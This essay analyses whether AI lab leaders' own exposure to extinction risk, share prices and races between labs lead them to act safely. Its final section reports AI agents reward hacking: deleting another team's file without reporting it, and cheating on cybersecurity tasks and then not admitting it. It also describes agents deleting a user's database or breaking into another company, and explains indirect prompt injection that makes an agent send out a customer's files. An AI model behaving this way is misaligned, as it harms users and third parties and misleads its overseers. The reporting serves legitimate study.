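Leaders have a reason to spend more than these figures imply, because they mostly spend other people's money. If extra testing costs the company $1 billion and the leader owns 2% of the shares, the leader's part of the cost is $20 million. The testing is then worth it to them if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 2 percentage points. For the world as a whole, a reduction of one in eight million would justify the same $1 billion. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who weighs everybody's welfare would give up a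 substantial share of the economy's consumption to avoid a risk of extinction that looks almost negligible.

### Why large risks are different

Multiplying the risk of death by a fixed value works only when the risk is small. It would price a 50% chance of death at $500 million for the leader in the example, but few people would accept that chance for any amount of money. They couldn't spend the money if they died, and an extra million adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

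Let *u(w)* be how good life is with wealth *w*, and let death count as zero. Someone who thinks this way accepts a risk of death *p* in return for a gain *c* only if

(1 − *p*) · *u(w + c)* ≥ *u(w)*

Suppose the leader has $100 million, and life with that much is already 90% as good as any amount of money could make it. Then no gain can make up for a 10% risk, because even the best life imaginable, with a 90% chance of living it, is worth no more than the life the leader already has. The curve *u(w)* = *w*/(*w* + 11.1), with wealth in millions of dollars, fits these assumptions and values small risks at $1 billion per life. On this curve the leader would need a payment, in millions of dollars, of

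*c* = 1,000*p* / (1 − 10*p*)

| Added chance of death | Chance × $1 billion | Payment the leader would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | about $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $1.01 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $11 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 9% | $90 million | $900 million |
| 10% or more | $100 million or more | No payment is enough |

The 10% limit depends on the invented curve. It would be higher for someone who would get much more out of a larger fortune, and lower for someone content with what they have.

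Shared danger can therefore stop a leader from taking a risk if the risk is large, the leader believes it is real, and the leader's own decision controls it. Leaving aside rivals and the benefits a leader may expect from AI, someone who thought a release had a 20% chance of killing everyone would refuse any amount of money to go ahead. The same leader would accept a 0.01% chance for about $100,000, which a modest bonus would cover, even though the expected harm to the world would be $820 billion.

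How much of the risk a company controls matters because estimates such as Hubinger's are for AI as a whole. If one company's extra safeguards would lower the total risk from 10% to 9.9%, they are worth only about $1 million to its leader.

### A pilot, a submersible and people elsewhere

An airline pilot shares the passengers' danger. Suppose 200 people are on board, including the pilot, and each values their life at $10 million. A check that lowers the chance of a fatal crash by one in a million is worth $10 to the pilot and $2,000 to everyone aboard. The pilot will probably do it if it takes a minute, but would not pay $500 for it. Much of the care that pilots take requires only attention, so bearing a small share of the harm is enough to motivate it. Managers on the ground decide on expensive care, such as replacing worn parts, and regulators require and inspect that maintenance rather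 than rely on the managers' concern for their own safety. Managers of an AI laboratory share the danger as a pilot does, but the precautions they have to decide on are often expensive.

The argument from shared fate also depends on people wanting to live. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing himself and the other 149 people on board.

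Stockton Rush, the founder of OceanGate, wanted to live and still took a fatal risk. In June 2023 his submersible *Titan* imploded while descending to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing him and the four people with him. Rush had chosen to make the hull from carbon fibre, an unusual material for carrying people to that depth, and had declined to have an outside body certify the vessel. In 2018 his company dismissed its director of marine operations, who had raised concerns about the hull, and more than 30 people in the industry warned Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the disaster had been preventable.

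The risk was large and Rush controlled it, but he seems not to have believed in it. *Titan* had already reached the wreck and come back several times, which may have reassured him. The threat of a lawsuit can fail for the same reason, since a founder who is sure the hull will hold doesn't expect to be sued. An inspector or an insurer would at least have made a separate estimate of the danger. One notorious death is a poor guide to how often fear fails to deter founders, though, because those who quietly scrap a dangerous vessel don't make the news.

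Most catastrophes would kill only some people. If a disaster killed 100 million people at random, the AI company's leader would have about a 1.2% chance of dying, an expected loss of roughly $12 million if the leader's life is valued at $1 billion. The lives lost would be worth $100 trillion at $1 million each, so the leader again bears about one part in 8.2 million of the loss. In real disasters, though, some people are more exposed than others. An attack on a distant country's electricity grid might not affect the developer's staff at all, and in a pandemic a rich person can isolate in comfort. Foreign victims might still be able to sue, so liability could matter more than shared danger in a disaster that does not reach the developer's country.

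Shared fate also leaves out people who are not yet born. Suppose extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, and each matters as much as a life today. The harm is then about 13 times as large as if only people alive today counted, but the leader still has only one life to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone from existing is a harm, but the problem remains even if it is not. A decision made this year might lead to a disaster that kills people alive in 2110, when nearly everyone who made the decision would already be dead.

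### Why share prices leave out extinction

Investors' fear of extinction does not make a developer more careful, even though investors share the danger and managers care about the share price. A share is a claim on future profits. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to collect those profits or the payments on a government bond, so the risk of extinction gives investors no reason to sell the share and buy the bond.

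Extinction sets the return on stocks and bonds alike at −100%, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Suppose that next year a share in an AI company will be worth $200 and a government bond $100, provided anyone is alive. If investors come to believe there is a 1% chance that nobody will be, they will pay about 1% less today for both. The share still costs as many bonds as before, so an investor gains nothing by selling it to buy bonds.

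Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general form. Let *Y* and *Y′* be what two assets will pay on the same future date, and let *M* be the value that investors place today on a dollar in each possible future. The ratio of the two prices is

E[*MY*] / E[*MY′*]

where E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. After extinction *M* is zero, because nobody is there to want the dollar. If the chance of extinction is *q*, the top and the bottom of the ratio both contain the factor 1 − *q*, and it cancels. The ratio depends only on futures that someone lives to see.

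A company that makes extinction more likely therefore loses no larger a share of its market value than its rivals do. Suppose a release by Anthropic raised the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and investors knew it. They would pay roughly 0.1% less for Anthropic's shares, and also for those of its most careful competitor. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, that is a loss of $1.75 billion, less than a hundredth of the value it lost between the opening and the close that day. An investor who thought the market was ignoring the danger couldn't profit by betting against the company, because the bet would pay off only after everyone was dead.

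Investors do lose money in catastrophes that people survive, and their losses can come from companies other than the developer. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every large listed company. An Anthropic model then disables power grids and payment systems, causing $10 trillion of harm, of which $3 trillion falls on those companies. The fund loses $30 billion, more than the $17.5 billion its Anthropic stake was worth. It would want Anthropic to spend heavily on prevention even if no court made Anthropic pay. Shareholders as a group bear 30% of the harm in this example, a far larger share than the leader bears. But shareholders can affect safety only if managers answer to them, and share prices are a poor measure of deaths.

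Analysts tend to focus on how a failure would affect the AI company itself. One analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats a rogue model as an operational risk that could cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower deployment and lost trust. All of these losses depend on customers, courts and regulators still existing.

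### What interest rates can show

If extinction risk lowers the price of every claim on the future, it should raise interest rates. A saver who lends $100 for a year and wants $102 back will want about $103 if there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. Chow and colleagues start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

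Here *ρ* is people's impatience, including the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. In the paper's example, *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, the paper's definition of a successful AI transformation, gives 31%. People have little reason to save if they expect either to be far richer or to die soon. Very high rates could therefore mean that investors expected AI to transform the world, but they would not show whether investors expected to survive it.

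Interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as an online essay. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly mistaken. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

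The argument about extinction depends on people saving less when they fear death. Studies of individuals support this. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on dangers that threaten everyone is weaker, since studies have found both positive and negative correlations between saving and the fear of nuclear war. People who fear extinction might still reasonably save, because savings are useful only if people survive.

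Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on American government bonds around 30 releases of AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had made investors more afraid of extinction, or more confident of rapid growth, yields should have risen. On average they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters expecting general AI sooner. The S&P 500 index and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed no similar pattern.

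One simple model would explain the bond results if each release had lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. "Extreme" here includes unlimited plenty as well as extinction. Over 30 releases that would add up to nearly 3 points, and Andrews and Farboodi accept that effects of this size may seem surprisingly large. They also found that ordinary bonds had risen in price relative to inflation-linked bonds. A change in the chance of extinction affects both equally, so it cannot fully explain the results.

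In other models, interest rates fall without any change in extinction risk. In Caleb Maresca's model, covered in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls almost to zero. AI moves wealth towards people who invest in risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds may end up poorer. With so many possible explanations, nobody can yet work out from bond prices how likely investors think extinction is. Even a clear signal would do little to make a laboratory careful, because a higher interest rate raises costs for every borrower, including companies unrelated to AI.

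### How investors received Anthropic's warning

In its prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic told investors about concerns, some from inside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report, suggested that ordinary investors would find it unusually hard to weigh the technology's promise against its dangers.

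*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The filing says little about those risks because a prospectus is meant to tell buyers what could make their shares worth less. Harm to other people belongs in it only to the extent that the company might have to pay for it.

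Many investors had already decided not to worry about extinction. In September, after the Anthropic researcher's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed joke risk factors, including one that gave no guarantee that the company's products would not bring down civilisation. The analysts interviewed in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were serious but no more alarmed. Naveen Sarma, of the rating agency S&P, said that the end of civilisation didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, of Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the attention was helpful before a share sale. Some investors saw the danger as good for business, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

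Others worried about losses they would survive. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, was more concerned about a failure like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out a good part of that company's market value.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The day's trading doesn't show whether buyers thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or believed the warning of extinction but saw no reason to pay less for Anthropic than for other assets, which extinction would also make worthless.

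## Why people who share the danger may still take the risk

An AI laboratory leader's fear of dying in a catastrophe may not be enough to prevent one. The leader may face pressure from rivals, doubt the danger, or expect AI to help them live much longer. People who see the danger may have no say in the decision.

### Racing against other developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome, because the losers never finish.

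A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.

If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how able they are and both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, despite a 10% chance that its own victory kills everyone. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too.

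A further small cut, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e*, so the gain is *ε* · *s* · *e*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and its victory is now more dangerous. The cuts stop when the two are equal:

*s* · *e*/*µ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

In the example, both teams end up with safety of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if neither had cut safety.

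With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The general solution for *n* teams is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Knowing more about a rival's ability can make the race more dangerous. If both teams in the first example could see each other's ability, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

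Enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption, because it means a leader considers a rival's success as bad as dying. If two teams dislike losing only half as much as dying, the race does no harm unless they know something about their abilities. Enmity may be fairly low between American companies, but it could be much higher between countries. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave this as one reason for not stopping: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

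A leader may also say that someone else would build the system anyway. Suppose a laboratory's system would have a chance *p* of killing everyone. If the laboratory stops, there is a chance *r* that a rival builds a similar system, which would have a chance *q* of killing everyone. Stopping lowers the leader's own risk of death by

*p* − *r* · *q*

If *p* and *q* are both 10% and the rival is certain to go ahead, the leader gains nothing by stopping. If the rival has only a 60% chance of going ahead, stopping lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. If the rival is certain to go ahead and its system would carry a 15% risk, stopping makes the leader less safe. Laboratories that see themselves as unusually careful can use this last case to justify staying in front, but any laboratory can see itself that way.

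The excuse also depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. If each laboratory's model could independently escape and cause a disaster, two models with a 10% risk each would together create a 19% risk of at least one disaster. Stopping one would lower that risk by 9 percentage points, even if the other went ahead.

Dropping out can also make the remaining teams more careful. In the race model with five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team leaves and the others know it, the chance falls to 50%. The team that leaves gives up its chance of winning, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. At an enmity of 1, it would do better to stay. So even if someone else is certain to build the system, whether a team's leader gains by dropping out depends on how much that leader minds losing.

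Racing also discourages safety research. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil notes that rivals can copy a safety discovery once it is known, so the laboratory that paid for it gets little advantage over them. Shared danger helps, because the head of a laboratory who could die from a rival's mistake gains when the rival copies the discovery. But they would gain just as much if the rival had paid for the research, so they still have a reason to let the rival pay.

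A leader in a race can overestimate the threat from a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

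### Underestimating the danger

When several people can each decide to take a risk, the one who goes ahead is likely to be the one who thinks the risk is smallest. Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will be above it. If five people estimate the value of a jar holding $10 with a typical error of $2, the highest estimate will average about $12.30, and a person who bids that much will lose money.

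Three petroleum engineers described the problem in 1971, after oil companies had earned surprisingly little from offshore leases won at auction. Low returns can have other causes, so economists ran laboratory experiments. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, report that inexperienced bidders regularly overpaid, and that experienced industry executives did as badly as students.

Bostrom and his co-authors describe a "unilateralist's curse" that affects even people who want to do good. In their model, several people can each launch a project that affects everybody, and each does so if they estimate its value to be positive. The estimates contain random errors, and one person who overestimates its value is enough to launch a harmful project. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often, even if nobody is biased or selfish.

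Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each laboratory's leader would release it only if they thought the chance was below 5%. Suppose also that a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so each leader has about a 16% chance of putting the risk below 5%. The chance that at least one of *N* leaders does so is

1 − (1 − 0.159)^*N*

| Laboratories able to release the system | Chance that at least one does |
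|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |

Sharing the danger doesn't deter a leader who sincerely believes the AI system is fairly safe, because fear depends on the leader's own estimate of the risk and not on the true risk. Stockton Rush, who died aboard his own submersible, seems to have sincerely believed it was fairly safe.

A leader who understands the curse can correct for it by demanding a wider margin of safety. Under the paper's assumptions, if four people could each launch the project, each should go ahead only if their estimate is favourable by at least one typical error. In the AI example, each of the four leaders would release the system only if they put the risk below 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of them released it would fall from 50% to 9%.

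The real effect may be smaller than these figures imply, because laboratories read the same research and run similar tests. If all their estimates were wrong in the same way, five laboratories would be no more likely to release the system than one, but nobody would be able to notice the mistake.

Experience is another possible remedy, but a limited one. Bidders in Kagel and Levin's experiments learned to avoid overpaying after enough auctions, but those who had learned against a few rivals overpaid again when they faced more. A developer can learn from repeated small failures, but not from an extinction, which can happen only once.

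*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, objects that people acting alone have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold most people back. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that following their advice might not have improved history. But the essay accepts that caution is warranted in dangerous areas such as weapons technology. Competition also pushes AI laboratories forward, which weakens the argument that they already hold back too much.

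The curse also affects attempts to slow down, because a single laboratory that thinks the danger is exaggerated can block an agreement that works only if every laboratory signs. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in young industries with many start-ups funded by venture capital, so errors about the danger may not be random. But none of this explains why someone who openly puts the risk of extinction above 10% would carry on.

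### What survivors would gain

People might accept a large risk if they expected AI to make their lives much better or longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction that a society should accept in return for such benefits. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. At *γ* = 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become.

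Jones assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The table shows the largest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10% or makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. It also shows how that limit changes if AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
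|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% figure shows why money alone justifies so little risk at higher values of *γ*. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what the average American spends in a year. At *γ* = 2, this means that life today is already six-sevenths as good as unlimited wealth could make it. AI could add at most the remaining seventh, and ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, once later years are discounted. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

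1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. An extra century of life is worth a great deal even to someone who already has all the money they could use, so the prospect of it raises the acceptable risk to about 30%.

Nick Bostrom looks at the choice from the point of view of people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, increases a person's life expectancy if

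(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This figure is so high because 1,400 years of life are counted as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Someone who discounts each future year by 3%, one of the rates he considers, should refuse a risk above about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit without discounting would be 33%. Even with these lower limits, a perfectly self-interested person could accept an enormous risk.

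The interests of living people and of humanity differ most over how long to wait. Delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, living people do best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is their yearly chance of dying after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger.

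Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. For an average person, *m*₀ is 2.5%. The same formula works for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, if *m*₀ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and a successful superintelligence would remove it.

| Aim | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
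| The longest life for an average person alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| The best chance of survival for humanity | 29 years | 0.9% |

Waiting 29 years would be a very bad choice for the average person, who would have a 52% chance of dying first, but a good one for humanity. New people replace those who die of old age, but no one would be born after an extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, likewise finds that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks than humanity should. Binder worries that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because a technique that lowers the risk from 30% to 15% could persuade a selfish leader to launch a system they would otherwise have left alone.

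Concern for future generations can favour either caution or risk. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this compares using AI now with never using it. If a delay would make AI safer, later generations could have the longer lives at lower risk. Jones also notes that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

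A leader's tiny share of the total harm matters less for deciding when to launch than for deciding how much to spend on safety, because the leader's share of the benefit is tiny too. A self-interested leader might therefore launch at about the same time as the average person would want. Bostrom's reasoning implies that rich and healthy people should be more patient than most, since they have more to lose, and that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from haste. But the people who build the first superintelligence might also win extraordinary profits and glory, which would give them a reason to hurry.

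Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, although a cure for ageing would help him more than a young person. The comparison to surgery is also flawed, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas an AI company would impose the risk on eight billion people who may judge the odds differently. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper and says that the results don't imply any particular policy. His practical advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then be ready to pause briefly before using it.

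### Who decides, who profits and who sees the danger

A company may take a risk that nobody who works there would personally accept. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected to the advice. Neither the engineers nor the managers were on board when the shuttle broke apart, killing seven astronauts.

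An AI company's managers would share the danger, but they may not know what their researchers know. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could lose sight of parts of its operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. The people who see a danger most clearly may then be a few specialists who check the models' work.

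Disagreement can also shrink when worried people leave. Suppose five members of a ten-person team put the risk of disaster at 20% and the other five put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If three of the worried members resign, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind and the system is no safer. A manager who relies on the team's average would become more confident for no good reason.

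Shareholders profit from a company but may know the least about its dangers, because they can't see most of its internal tests. Their money still pays for its growth, and managers have reason to please them. An employee who owns shares has a conflict of interest, since reporting a danger could reduce their own wealth.

Companies can bring these roles together by giving safety staff a veto or letting them report directly to the board. It also helps if the leader understands the danger. But divided roles can't explain why Amodei carries on, since he runs Anthropic, has become a billionaire from it, and says publicly that AI might destroy humanity.

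### What leaders say and do

Amodei estimates the danger at between 10% and 25%. On Jones's figures, that is too high to accept for wealth alone if *γ* is 2 or 3, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. It is also far below Bostrom's 97%. So a person could believe Amodei's estimate, want to live, and still build AI without contradicting themselves.

He gives several reasons, so his conduct doesn't show which one motivates him. In the essay that Ortutay reports, he wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He cited authoritarian states, which is an argument about racing, and the "great benefits" of AI. He added that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He may also think that Anthropic reduces the total risk from AI. Someone who underestimated the danger of their own laboratory's work could give the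 same reasons.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the danger at above 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk, so his staying at the company is consistent with fearing later models. His job is to make those later models safer, and if he thinks he is good at it, he would expect leaving to put him in more danger.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation in September prompted Hubinger's statement, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Self-preservation doesn't explain such a resignation well, because an AI researcher who resigns is as exposed to extinction as before, whereas a worried passenger could have avoided the danger by refusing to board Rush's submersible. Coxon may have hoped that a public warning would lower the risk for everyone, or may not have wanted to take part. Either motive is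 evidence that some insiders take the danger seriously, though one resignation can't show how many do.

Developers have also limited access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, saying that the model's hacking ability had improved sharply. It let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, an outside research group that reviewed the model, agreed that it was much better at exploiting flaws but found less clear evidence that it was better at finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

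The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales for a couple of months when it sees a specific danger. It provides little evidence about whether the company's leaders feared for their lives, because criminals with a better hacking tool would mainly have harmed other people and businesses. The company also had commercial reasons for caution. A wave of attacks could have led to lawsuits and angry customers, and potential buyers could learn from the announcement how powerful the model was.

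Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay on 30 November 2026, saying the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No specific incident prompted the delay. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

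This delay is harder to explain as a response to lawsuits or customers, since nothing had gone wrong and the model did not yet exist. Both it and OpenAI's pause in September also count against the simplest version of the race, in which no laboratory slows down alone. But the delay is only six weeks. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year, six weeks of it lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, though moving 100 people to safety projects could increase the reduction. Bostrom wrote earlier in the year that the leading laboratory was only a few months ahead, so it may be able to delay six weeks and keep its lead.

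The timing is also consistent with motives less personal than fear or conscience. Anthropic had completed its record share sale less than two weeks earlier, so the announcement couldn't reduce what it raised. In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for governments to block models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. A leader who feared both a disaster and losing the race would want rules that slowed everyone down, but so would a company that expected to meet them more easily than its rivals. A delay that continued after a competitor had overtaken Anthropic would be much stronger evidence of fear or conscience, because the company would then be losing the race in order to be careful.

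## Whether misalignment is better priced than misuse

A model that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and its maker is often the first to suffer. A model that helps a terrorist may work perfectly for everyone who pays for it. This contrast suggests that governments could leave misalignment to the companies and concentrate on misuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Misuse mostly hurts outsiders.
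2. A misaligned model also hurts its maker and disappoints its customers.
3. Developers act on harms they bear.
4. So developers will fix misalignment without outside pressure, but they won't fix misuse.

Trout comes closest to defending this conclusion, because he expects competition to fix the faults that customers notice, but he doesn't extend that expectation to catastrophes. Weil holds that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk, and he makes no exception for misalignment.

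### Who gets hurt

Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would be people outside the developer, so the claim about misuse is broadly right. But an epidemic would also endanger the developer's staff and their families, whereas a misaligned agent that shut down hospitals on another continent might not affect them.

Misuse can hurt customers too. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a customer's AI agent follows them, which might mean sending the attacker the customer's files. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to such attacks, while attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Customers have good reason to avoid a model that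 strangers can hijack, so developers bear part of the cost of this kind of misuse.

Trout separates product accidents, which harm customers, from accidents that harm third parties. Both misuse and misalignment can do either.

| | Mostly harms customers | Mostly harms outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker hijacks a customer's agent and steals files | A terrorist uses a model to start an epidemic |
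| Misalignment | A coding agent deletes its user's database | Agents in an internal test break into another company |

Markets penalize developers for the harms in the left-hand column. The four-step argument works only if misalignment belongs mainly in that column and misuse mainly in the right-hand one.

### Faults that customers notice

Trout's main example of a fault that markets punish is hallucination, where a model presents invented information as fact. Businesses hesitate to use an unreliable model for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its rivals. This gives developers a reason to try even if no regulator requires it.

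Reward hacking is a similar fault, in which an agent cheats by finding a shortcut that satisfies the check on its work without doing the job properly. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

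The results, which the company published in December 2026 in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, varied enormously.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

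The best scores are good evidence that developers can reduce a visible fault to a low level. The small differences between leading models mean little, because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the best model's cheating rate of 0.8% and the worst model's 62.8%. All these companies sell to people who want the work done honestly, so commercial pressure has evidently worked much better on some products than on others, even within Google.

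Buyers may tolerate more cheating from a model that is cheaper or faster, or they may not know that it cheats. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit it when questioned. A customer who receives finished work and a reassuring summary may have no reason to complain.

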